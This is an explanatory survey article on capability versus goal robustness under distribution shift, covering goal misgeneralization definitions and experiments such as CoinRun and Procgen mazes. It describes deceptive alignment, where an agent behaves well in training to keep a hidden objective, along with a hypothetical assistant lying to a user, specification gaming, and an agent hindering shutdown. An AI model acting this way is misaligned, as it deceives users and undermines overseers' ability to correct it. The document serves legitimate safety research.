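# Capability robustness and goal robustness under distribution shift

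## Distribution shift and the idea of robustness

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a machine-learning system encounters in training and those it encounters in use. Robustness is the capacity to keep performing well despite that difference. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings but used in a noisy street faces a distribution shift, and it is robust if its transcripts stay accurate. Most research has treated robustness as a single quantity. Some AI safety researchers instead divide it into capability robustness, which means staying competent in a new situation, and goal robustness, which means continuing to pursue the intended goal there.

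### Training data and test data

In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. These examples are a sample from a distribution, a wider pool of inputs in which some kinds are common and others rare. To find out whether a model has learned anything beyond the examples, researchers usually split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out that a random split draws both parts from the same distribution, so a high score is evidence only about new inputs of the familiar kind (in-distribution inputs). Inputs unlike those used in training are called off-distribution.

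Models in practical use often receive inputs from outside their training distribution. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) assembles ten datasets based on real cases, such as a tumour detector trained on tissue slides from a few hospitals and used at another, or a program that identifies animals in pictures from camera traps that were not in its training data. Each hospital or camera is a domain d with its own distribution P_d, and the training data are a mixture, P_train = Σ q_d P_d, where the weight q_d is the domain's share of the data. A shift is a change in the weights. If a hospital had weight zero in training, its slides are new to the model. If its weight was already above zero and rises, the slides are familiar, but mistakes on them count for more. This milder shift can still lower overall accuracy considerably. A model that classified land use from satellite images was right 55.3%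 of the time in the Americas and 32.8% of the time in Africa, although its training data covered both.

Those figures describe models from 2020 and are now out of date. Today's systems mostly begin with pretraining, which is training on a large, broad dataset before the system is adapted to a particular task. OpenAI's image model CLIP, for example, was pretrained on pictures paired with text. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm, has a separate fine-tuned version for each of four groups of simulated tabletop tasks. Pretraining also affects how much accuracy a model loses under distribution shift. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), most models trained only on ImageNet,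 a standard collection of labelled photographs, lose about 12 percentage points on a newly collected version of its test set, while CLIP loses about 6.

### Spurious features

Accuracy falls partly because a model can learn spurious features, which predict the right answer in the training data but not in general. Suppose that most photographs of cows in a training set show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can reach a low training error by relying on the landscape, labelling green scenes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it will then fail on a cow at the beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) uses this thought experiment and calls a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past.

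Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia on X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess well from how common pneumonia was there. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) documents photographs of bees on a bird feeder that an image classifier labelled "hummingbird" because the feeder outweighed the visible bees as a cue.

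An ordinary test set does not expose such a rule, because it contains the same coincidence as the training set. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy task in which a small network has to tell stars from moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network could therefore classify the images by at least three rules, using shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). It used position, so it did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the experimenters varied the layout. The experimenters had meant the task to be about shape, but nothing in the training data favoured shape over position.

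Results for recent models are mixed. *SpurLens* (2025) measured how much worse multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, recognise an object when something that usually appears with it is missing. For the ruffed grouse and moss, the gap fell from 16.0 points in Qwen2-VL to 2.0 in the later Qwen 3.5. For the black grouse and grass, it rose from 8.7 points to 14.7 between the same two models.

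### Reward and policy

A classifier only labels its inputs. Describing a system that acts requires two more terms, reward and policy. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives a numerical score, the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action for each thing the system may observe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot's reward might be a point for every moment in which it sees no mess, and its policy determines what it does when its camera picks up a spill. This reward is faulty because the robot could earn it by disabling its own vision. The fault is in the designer's scoring and could appear without any distribution shift.

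Reward shapes the policy during training, and the policy is then deployed. In a new building, the robot may receive no reward but will still act. A designer could therefore write a faultless reward and still release a policy that, in the new building, does something the reward would never have reinforced. Some policies are also trained without reward. OpenVLA, for example, learned its policy by imitating recorded demonstrations.

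### Robustness as one number

Researchers usually measure robustness by subtracting a model's accuracy on a shifted test set from its accuracy on an ordinary one. A model that labels 90% of ordinary photographs correctly and 60% of shifted ones has a drop of 30 percentage points. A smaller drop means the model is more robust.

The drop in accuracy from ordinary to shifted data can be a misleading measure of robustness. A classifier that guesses at random, for example, has no drop. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare a model that goes from 80% to 75% with one that goes from 90% to 76%. The first has a much smaller drop but is less accurate on both test sets. They found that among 78 standard ImageNet models, accuracy on the ordinary test set predicted accuracy on the shifted one almost perfectly. They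 fitted a curve β to that trend and defined effective robustness as ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁), where acc₁ is accuracy on ordinary data and acc₂ is accuracy on shifted data. A model on the trend has ρ = 0 however accurate it is, and only a model above the trend counts as unusually robust. *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (2023) also warns that a method can close the gap between the two accuracies while lowering both.

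Neither measure shows what kind of mistake a system makes. Suppose two classifiers sort cows from camels, and the accuracy of both falls from 90% to 60%. The first uses the animal's appearance. Out of 100 ordinary photographs, it recognises the animal in 80 and guesses at random on the other 20, getting 90 right. Out of 100 photographs taken in fog, it recognises the animal in 20 and guesses on the other 80, getting 60 right. The second uses only the landscape, which it always identifies correctly. In the ordinary set, 90 of the 100 animals stand in their usual landscape, but in a set from a new country only 60 do. A better camera would fix the first classifier's errors in fog. It would not change the second's score, because those errors come from sorting photographs by landscape when the intended task was to sort them by animal.

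Arjovsky and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to build a controlled version of the classifier that relies on landscape. The model had to say whether a digit was low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The experimenters flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model using only the digit's shape could be right at most 75% of the time. They also coloured every digit red or green. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test set. A network with standard training scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, where guessing would have scored 50%. A model must have learned a good deal to score so far below chance, since reversing each of its answers would make it right 82.9% of the time. Here the test score is enough to show that the network learned the wrong rule, but only because there were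 two labels and the experimenters had almost completely reversed the correlation. If colour had agreed with the label half of the time in the test, the same network would have scored near 50% and appeared to be guessing.

Tests of robots have the same ambiguity. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten models with success rates between 76.5% and 97.6% on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, changing one aspect of the scene at a time. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, fell from 97.1% to 59.7% when the camera moved and to 37.2% when the arm started in a different pose. It fell by only 15.6 percentage points when the instructions were reworded, but this is weak evidence that the model understood them, because success on one group of tasks hardly changed when the instruction was left blank. When the instruction named a different object in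 the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and recordings showed that the models still tended to carry out the original task.

Success rates alone therefore didn't reveal how the models behaved. A model whose score fell only modestly was making little use of its instructions, and an arm that scored near zero was carrying out the wrong task. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) saw a different failure on similar tasks. When they removed the bottle of salad dressing that the robot was supposed to pick up, the arm still tried to grasp it where it usually stood. They attributed this to memorised movements. This looks more like a failure to perceive the scene than a misdirected skill, but a table of success rates doesn't distinguish it from the arm reaching for the soup, since both are failed attempts.

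Robot models have improved since. *Foresight Forcing* (2026) reports 84.5% overall on LIBERO-Plus for a model trained only on the original, unperturbed demonstrations. Models still have weak spots. The one in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reaches 88.1% under sensor noise but loses 21.3 points when the objects change places. Reporting has changed less than the scores. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), which tests longer household tasks, still expresses robustness as a fall from a clean success rate, from 0.738 to 0.550, 0.225 and then 0 as blur in the camera image increases. That is probably good enough for blur, since a robot that cannot see has few ways to fail other than through lack of capability.

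### Distribution shift on the 2016 safety agenda

Safety researchers took up the subject well before these robot tests existed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists five research problems: avoiding negative side effects, avoiding reward hacking (a system gaming its own reward), overseeing a system when checks are expensive, exploring safely, and being robust to distributional shift. Olah (2016) announced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He complained that most earlier talk of AI risk had been hypothetical and speculative, and wanted to ground it in real machine learning. Distribution shift suited that purpose because engineers already ran into it in ordinary products.

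Amodei and colleagues worried most about errors made with high confidence. Some of them had seen speech systems trained on clean speech do badly on noisy speech, yet often be highly confident in their wrong transcriptions. A cleaning robot might use harsh chemicals meant for factory floors in an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap. A system controlling electricity might confidently misjudge one region's needs and overload the grid. Safety checks that rely on a learned component, such as a vision system that confirms a route is clear, could fail silently at the same time. They therefore wanted systems that often perform well under distribution shift and can detect when they are performing badly.

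The paper also sorts its problems by cause. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Distribution shift belongs with the cases in which the designer specified the correct objective and the system would have behaved correctly with "perfect beliefs", but the data was poor or the model was too weak. In the paper's examples of shift, the system misjudges its surroundings. The scheme has no obvious place for a system that judges its surroundings correctly but uses that knowledge for something other than the specified objective.

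Later agendas kept much the same division. According to *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Ortega and Maini (2018) separated problems of specification, robustness and assurance; its example of a robustness failure is a robot vacuum cleaner that breaks an unfamiliar vase because it has not learned that vases are fragile. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) put resilience to off-distribution situations under one heading and the match between a system's goals and its designers' intentions under another. A goal that looks right throughout training and diverges from the intended one only after a shift does not fit neatly under either heading. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, addressed this gap by treating competence and goal as separate dimensions. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, in *Objective Robustness in Deep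 Reinforcement Learning*, had the same gap in mind when they distinguished agents that use their skills for the wrong objective from agents that simply fail to do anything useful.

On the 2016 account, making a system more competent reduces the problem of distribution shift, because a system with better perception and wider experience acts on fewer false beliefs. Larger models with broader pretraining have moved in that direction. This raises the question of whether any of the problem remains if they stay competent in new situations.

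## Staying competent and keeping the intended goal: the definitions

A system can stay competent in a new situation and still fail by using that competence for the wrong goal. In a short 2019 note, Mikulik distinguished this failure from an ordinary loss of competence. He had developed the idea with Joar Skalse, Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger while they were working on a longer report about learned optimization, but it didn't fit naturally into that report.

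### Two axes instead of one

In the first of Mikulik's two failures, the system breaks and does nothing useful. In the second, it robustly and competently achieves an objective other than the one it was trained for. Suppose a company moves its office-cleaning robot to a new building. If the lighting there confuses the camera, the robot may just bump into furniture. But perhaps everything left on desks in the old building was rubbish, and the robot learned to clear desks. It will then clear the new desks efficiently, even if that means throwing away contracts. Both robots score poorly, but for different reasons. Mikulik called his two axes capabilities and alignment, and they correspond to capability robustness and goal robustness.

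On this view, more capability robustness can make a system's behavior worse. If engineers improve the desk-clearing robot's camera and grip, it will throw away more contracts. Mikulik wrote that for some systems we might prefer total confusion in new situations to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. He considered the competent failure more dangerous in general, because a sufficiently capable agent might hinder human attempts to shut it down.

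He also matched the two failures to Paul Christiano's distinction between benign and malign failures. In a benign failure, the system doesn't know how to handle a novel situation and performs poorly. In a malign one, it uses its intelligence to pursue an unintended goal. A benign failure can still cause harm, since a confused controller could overload a power grid. But confused errors have no consistent aim, whereas a competent system with the wrong goal keeps working towards the same bad outcome and may get around obstacles.

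Mikulik admitted that neither axis had an obvious measure. Measuring competence separately from the goal requires first working out what the system was trying to do. A commenter on the note suggested using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, to find the reward that the system seems to pursue off-distribution. The experimenter would then train a new system on that reward and count the training steps it needs to do equally well. The count would be unreliable if the inferred reward were wrong. Another commenter expected scale to remove capability failures and make goal failures worse, which would make it more important to tell them apart.

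### Agents and devices

To measure goal robustness, we first have to decide whether a system has a goal at all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett noted that we can predict some things best from physical laws and others best by treating them as rational agents with beliefs and desires. Newtonian physics directly predicts the parabolic path of a falling stone, while saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "start heating if the temperature is too low" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it.

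*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this into a calculation. It describes a device by a direct rule that gives the probability of each next action based on what the system has observed and done so far. It describes an agent by a reward function and the assumption that the agent acts more or less optimally for that reward. Each description assigns a probability to the trajectory, the system's actual sequence of observations and actions. With even prior odds, Bayes' rule converts these probabilities into a probability that the system is an agent.

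Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. When the triangle followed the walls, a rule for turning at walls explained its path far better than any of the four balloons as a goal. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, the calculation still favoured an agent. A system can therefore count as pursuing a goal even if it does so rather badly.

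Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a formal definition on this method. Let τ be a trajectory, R a candidate reward function and d a device. Each candidate has a prior weight η, which expresses how plausible it is before anyone observes the system. The agent mixture is the probability of the trajectory averaged over all candidate goals:

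p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

The device mixture is the same average over devices:

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The term p_dev(τ | d) is the probability that device d, running in the environment, produces trajectory τ. The term p_agt(τ | R) requires a model of how an agent with goal R behaves. A common model makes it proportional to exp(R(τ)), so trajectories with more reward are exponentially more likely.

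Under their Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the off-distribution test environment is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces there. The low reward shows that the policy failed at the intended task, and the inequality shows that its behaviour still looks goal-directed. If reward is low and the device mixture is larger, the failure is one of capability. To find out which goal the policy seems to pursue, one computes a posterior distribution:

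η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

### A worked example

Imagine a robot that can step up, down, left or right on a 5 × 5 grid. If it steps into a wall, it stays where it is. In training, the robot always starts in the centre and a piece of cheese always lies in the top right corner. The designers want the robot to reach the cheese.

The two candidate goals are "reach the cheese" and "reach the top right corner", each with a prior weight of one half. The corner is a proxy, meaning that it coincided with the intended goal in training but may not later. The only device is a memorised habit, "right, right, up, up". Suppose an agent makes a best move for its goal with probability 0.9, split equally if there are two best moves, and the other moves share the remaining 0.1. The device also follows its habit with probability 0.9.

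In training, the robot goes right, right, up, up. Under either goal, up would have been as good as right for the first two steps, so those steps have probability 0.45 each. The last two have probability 0.9 each, so the whole route has probability 0.45² × 0.9² ≈ 0.164. Under the habit, every step has probability 0.9, so the route has probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656. The route is equally likely under the two goals and four times as likely under the habit.

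Now the experimenters start the robot in the bottom right corner and put the cheese in the bottom left. The robot could reach either the cheese or its old destination in four steps.

| Route in the test | Probability if the goal is the corner | Probability if the goal is the cheese | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up, up, up, up | 0.656 | 0.000004 | 0.328 | 0.0009 | goal misgeneralization |
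| right, right, up, up | 0.0009 | 0.000002 | 0.00045 | 0.656 | capability failure |
| left, left, left, left | 0.000004 | 0.656 | 0.328 | 0.000001 | success |

On the first route, every step is the only best move towards the corner, so the corner goal gives the route a probability of 0.9⁴. The habit called for "right" on the first two steps, but the robot moved differently, so the habit gives the route a probability of (0.1/3)² × 0.9² = 0.0009. The agent mixture is about 364 times as large as the device mixture, and the posterior puts more than 99.99% on the corner. The robot acted competently but went to the wrong place. On the second route, the robot pushes against the wall twice and then stops halfway up the right-hand edge. The habit gives this route about 1,450 times the probability that the two goals together give it.

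The error rate of 0.1 was arbitrary. Orseau and colleagues avoid choosing one by averaging over all rates from 0 to 1. For the first route, this reduces the agent mixture's advantage from a factor of 364 to a factor of 28, but the conclusion stays the same.

The choice of devices matters more. Suppose we replace the single habit with all 256 possible sequences of four moves, equally weighted. Every route then has a probability of 1/256, or about 0.004, under the device mixture. All three test results stay the same, but the training route now looks like the work of an agent, by a factor of 42. The same behaviour looks more purposeful because the prior weight is spread over more habits.

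Langosco and colleagues checked their definition on a 20 × 20 grid. Their formula gave a 99.99% probability that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent, and a 6.7% probability for a path that imitated a robot lost outside its memorised route. They generated these paths by fixed rules, so the check shows that the formula sorts clear cases correctly, but not how well it would do on a trained network. The formula classified the lost robot as a device rather than an agent by a small margin, because mostly random movement fits both descriptions badly. Orseau and colleagues likewise found only a 92% probability that a system moving completely at random was a device.

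Langosco and colleagues trained agents, including one that ran past a coin to the end of a video-game level, and inferred their goals from experiments on behaviour without computing the mixtures. They acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further and questions whether this approach can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

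### A definition based on retraining

Definition 2.1 applies only to reinforcement learning. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) offers a definition for any learning system. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a developer can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch. The tuning might be a better prompt or a little fine-tuning. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, it amounts to doing that task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The model need not represent the goal internally.

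Their simplest example is a program that books flights for a user called Alice. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of the price, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three and dislikes stops most. The program has to infer the weights from her past choices. In one, she chose a non-stop night flight at a price of 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. Her real weights give these flights scores of −10, −12 and −13. The weights 1, −5 and 2 give them scores of 9, 1 and 3, so they predict the same choice.

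A program that learns the second set of weights will look correct until it has to choose between two non-stop flights, when it will pick the expensive night flight. Here "quick tuning" means changing the three weights. The program is capable of serving Alice, because someone could set the weights to her real ones. It isn't capable of finding the flight with the least time in daylight, because it has no feature for that.

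The two definitions conflict when a system skilfully pursues the wrong goal and could not have pursued the right one. Suppose the robot on the grid senses its own position but has no sensor for cheese. It goes straight to the old corner and gets no reward, so Definition 2.1 counts this as goal misgeneralization. Quick tuning could not enable it to find the cheese, so Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure. Their version seems more useful to an engineer, who would need to fit a sensor before retraining could help. It also suggests testing a failed system by fine-tuning it briefly to see whether the intended behaviour appears. But "quickly" has no fixed threshold, and Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional.

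### Faulty rewards and shortcuts

Specification gaming also produces competent behaviour that nobody wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its cases, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over and earned a high reward, because the reward was wrong. In goal misgeneralization, the reward can be correct, but the system scores badly on it in the new situation. *Outer vs inner misalignment* sorts failures by cause along similar lines, calling them "outer" if they come mainly from incorrect training rewards and "inner" if they come mainly from the way a system generalises from its training.

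The cause of a failure can be hard to establish, as with InstructGPT, a 2022 language model fine-tuned on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suspect that training included few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" worked as well in training as the intended goal, which would make this goal misgeneralization. But the developers had told raters to put helpfulness first. If raters would have preferred the advice on theft, the model did what its reward encouraged. One developer guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy, with only some raters favouring the harmful answer. Shah and colleagues do not decide between these explanations.

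The boundary also depends on what counts as the specification. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment. By that definition, always putting the cheese in the same corner is a specification error, so when the robot goes to the corner, it is no longer clearly a different kind of failure. The distinction is clearer if "specification" means only the reward or other feedback the system received in training.

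Shortcut learning in classifiers raises a different difficulty. Shah and colleagues discuss a classifier for wolves and huskies whose designers deliberately chose training photographs so that every picture of a wolf contained snow. It learned to answer "wolf" whenever there was snow. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow, and they treat detecting image features as the capability that survived. Under their definition, though, it also matters whether the network could quickly learn to tell the animals apart. If it had learned nothing about the animals' appearance, its failure would be one of capability.

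Langosco and colleagues restrict their definition to reinforcement learning partly for this reason. An agent's capabilities roughly correspond to its understanding of how the environment works, and its goal to what it treats as rewarding. A classifier only gives labels, so its capabilities and goal are much harder to separate. The snow classifier resembles Dennett's thermostat, since "it answers wolf when there is snow" is as simple as "it is trying to detect snow" and predicts the same answers. Describing a goal would be more informative for a robot that walked around obstacles to reach snow.

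### Internal search and deception

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), a longer report by Mikulik's collaborators, uses a narrower idea of a goal. In the report, a system is an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an explicitly represented objective. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but doesn't search for ways to do it, so it isn't an optimizer. The training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for good settings of the network. If the network it produces also searches, the report calls that network a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective.

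The mesa-objective can differ from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in a maze, where all the doors in training are red. The agent may learn to search for routes to doors or for routes to red things. If it learns to search for routes to red things, it will navigate reliably to the wrong place in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. They expect such a system to keep pursuing its mesa-objective under distribution shift, because it computes its actions directly from that objective.

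This account depends on what happens inside the network, while Definition 2.1 and Shah and colleagues' definition depend on what the system does or can quickly learn to do. Each phenomenon can occur without the other. A network with no internal search can still go competently to the wrong place, and a mesa-optimizer can have the correct objective.

The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is hard to classify. According to Orseau and colleagues, it plays at a high level even without the program's separate search through future moves. They regard it as entirely reactive, yet the simplest description of its play is that it wants to win, so it looks like an agent by their method. Whether it is a mesa-optimizer depends on whether its weights carry out some search of their own, and its moves alone cannot show that. If the same network played skilfully for something other than victory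 on an unfamiliar board, that could be goal misgeneralization whether or not it is a mesa-optimizer.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe a mesa-optimizer that behaves well in training to keep its own objective, which they call deceptive alignment. In their example, the designers want an agent to reach corner A of a small grid, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. There are five rounds, and training can change the agent only after round one and round two. If the agent goes to B in the first round, training will change its objective to A, and it will have reached B once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the remaining three.

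Deceptive alignment requires an agent to have an objective that extends beyond the next training update, to have some model of what training selects for, and to expect the threat of modification to end. Shah and colleagues treat deception as a possible result of goal misgeneralization, since a deceptive system and an obedient one could behave identically throughout training. But the robot went to the corner for a different reason. Its training never separated reaching the cheese from reaching the corner, and moving the cheese around in training might have prevented the mistake. A deceptively aligned agent could go to the cheese every time in training and still keep its other objective.

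One of Shah and colleagues' hypothetical examples falls between these cases. An AI assistant learns to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She usually meets friends in restaurants, so it acquires the goal of booking restaurants. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call. The assistant knows that she prefers this, but it tries to persuade her to go out and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. This is deliberate deception, but the assistant need not have hidden anything during training, because Alice wanted restaurant bookings then. It learned the wrong goal through ordinary goal misgeneralization and began lying only when her wishes conflicted with that goal. Training it on some requests for video calls might therefore have prevented the lie.

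## Experiments in which skills survived a shift and the goal did not

Researchers have trained real agents that fail in the same way as the imaginary restaurant-booking assistant. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues published what they describe as the first demonstrations. They used Procgen, a suite of simple arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. For each game, they trained agents on one version and tested them on another in which a proxy no longer coincided with the source of reward.

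The agents were neural networks whose only input was the pixels on the screen. Most trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. An agent that trains on only a few levels can memorise sequences of moves, and it would then lose its skill under a shift.

### CoinRun

*CoinRun* first appeared in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) as a test of how well agents handle unseen levels. The character starts at the far left and a coin lies at the far right. Touching an obstacle is fatal, and only the coin earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on this layout, then tested them with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still got past the obstacles and enemies, but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

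The reward was correct throughout, since agents were never rewarded for reaching the end. But in training the coin was always at the end, so running right earned as much reward as looking for the coin would have.

Langosco and colleagues counted the two kinds of failure separately. They recorded a capability failure when an agent died or got stuck without reaching the coin or the end, and measured this on levels like those in training, where the coin was usually in its old place. They recorded goal misgeneralization when an agent missed the coin and reached the end of a level where the coin had moved. Each case of goal misgeneralization is also evidence of skill, because the agent had to survive the whole level. In slides about the work, they distinguish this from a capability failure in the same game, which they produced by changing the contrast of the agent's image.

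An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, a retrained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The retrained agent ran straight past coins, and its small advantage may only mean that it died or got stuck less often. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and found that their agent's reward hardly changed. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar check, and their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that ignored it completely would have. So the coin may have slightly influenced some agents, but clearly not in the way the designers intended.

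When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 out of 100,000), the agents became much more likely to go for it in the test. Higher percentages helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another training algorithm and a network that had a memory. Once the coins in training lay anywhere in the last fifth of the level, their agents found coins anywhere in the test levels. But a designer can only apply this remedy after thinking to vary the coin's position. Shah and colleagues regard this as the main difficulty, because a training environment always has many fixed features and nobody can list them all in advance.

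### An actor and a critic with different proxies

Each *CoinRun* agent had an actor, the policy that chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. Training used the critic's estimates to adjust the actor. Langosco and colleagues examined both and found that they had learned different proxies.

The researchers tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates of future reward were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In training, the coin had always been next to the wall at the end of the level, and the critic seemed to have learned to predict reward from the wall.

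They then made the wall permeable. The critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall, but in all 114 cases in which the actor reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. An actor heading for what the critic rated most highly would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Ordinary levels could not distinguish "go to the wall" from "go right", because both produce the same route when the wall is solid. The result also means that repairing the critic might not be enough. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation.

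### Two mazes

In the first maze experiment, Maze I, the agent was a mouse and the reward was cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere in the test, the mouse still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner, enlarging the region in steps from size 1 to size 16. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. They found this somewhat surprising because the corner was by then an imperfect proxy even in training. Far less variety was enough in *CoinRun*, so there is no general figure for how much is needed.

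The second experiment (Maze II) removed position as a clue. In training, the mouse earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze. In the test, it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem. This is a failure only if the designers wanted the mouse to seek lines. The training had given it no reason to favour shape over colour, or the reverse.

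Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to examine this result more closely in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They noticed that the game shrinks its picture from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent receives it, which made the lines invisible about half of the time and the gems about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects, used small mazes without dead ends and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which determines a network's initial weights and its training levels. Most of the agents still chose the yellow gem over a red line, so poor visibility did not fully explain the result.

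They then swapped the red line for a green one. Many agents now chose the line, while others still chose the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to how screens encode colour. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, and a network receives the red, green and blue parts of an image as separate grids of numbers, so it can detect a yellow line through either the red grid or the green one. An agent that relies on the green grid can still detect a green line, but one that relies on the red grid can detect only the gem. In a further test against a black background, an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

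"Go to yellow things" was therefore only a rough description of what the original agents had learned. Repeating the same training with another seed could also produce a different goal. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A developer who trained and tested a single agent could not have known how typical it was.

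### Keys and Chests

The proxies in *CoinRun* and the original Maze I matched the reward perfectly during training. The match was looser in Keys and Chests, where the agent moves through a maze with keys and locked chests. Opening a chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce, and an agent that concentrated on collecting them would have plenty of chests to open on its way.

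Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio of keys to chests for the test. With three chests and six keys, for example, the last three keys are worthless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already held. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The agent probably learned about keys more easily than chests because it came across keys more often than it earned a reward.

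*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which tests a different training method, includes a rebuilt version of this game and a check on skill. Its test levels had at most three reachable chests, so an agent could use at most three keys. The researchers counted the keys in the agents' inventories and concluded that agents with low scores had kept enough skill to pursue the proxy and had not simply stopped functioning.

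### Partners, monsters, trees and language models

Shah and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a wider range of systems. They required each example to show good behaviour in training, bad behaviour after the shift, a skill that visibly survived, and a non-trivial task that the system now did almost perfectly. Their five examples are below, though they call the last only a possible case.

| Example | Skill that persisted | Intended goal | Goal pursued after the shift |
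|---|---|---|---|
| Following a partner | crossing terrain, imitating another agent | visit rewarding places in the right order | imitate the partner |
| Monster Gridworld | collecting apples and shields, dodging monsters | collect apples and avoid attacks | collect apples and shields |
| Tree Gridworld | chopping trees at a given speed | chop trees sustainably | chop trees as fast as possible |
| Linear expressions | questioning the user, arithmetic | find the value with as few questions as possible | ask at least one question, then find the value |
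| InstructGPT | answering questions, grammar | be helpful, truthful and harmless | be informative, even when this does harm |

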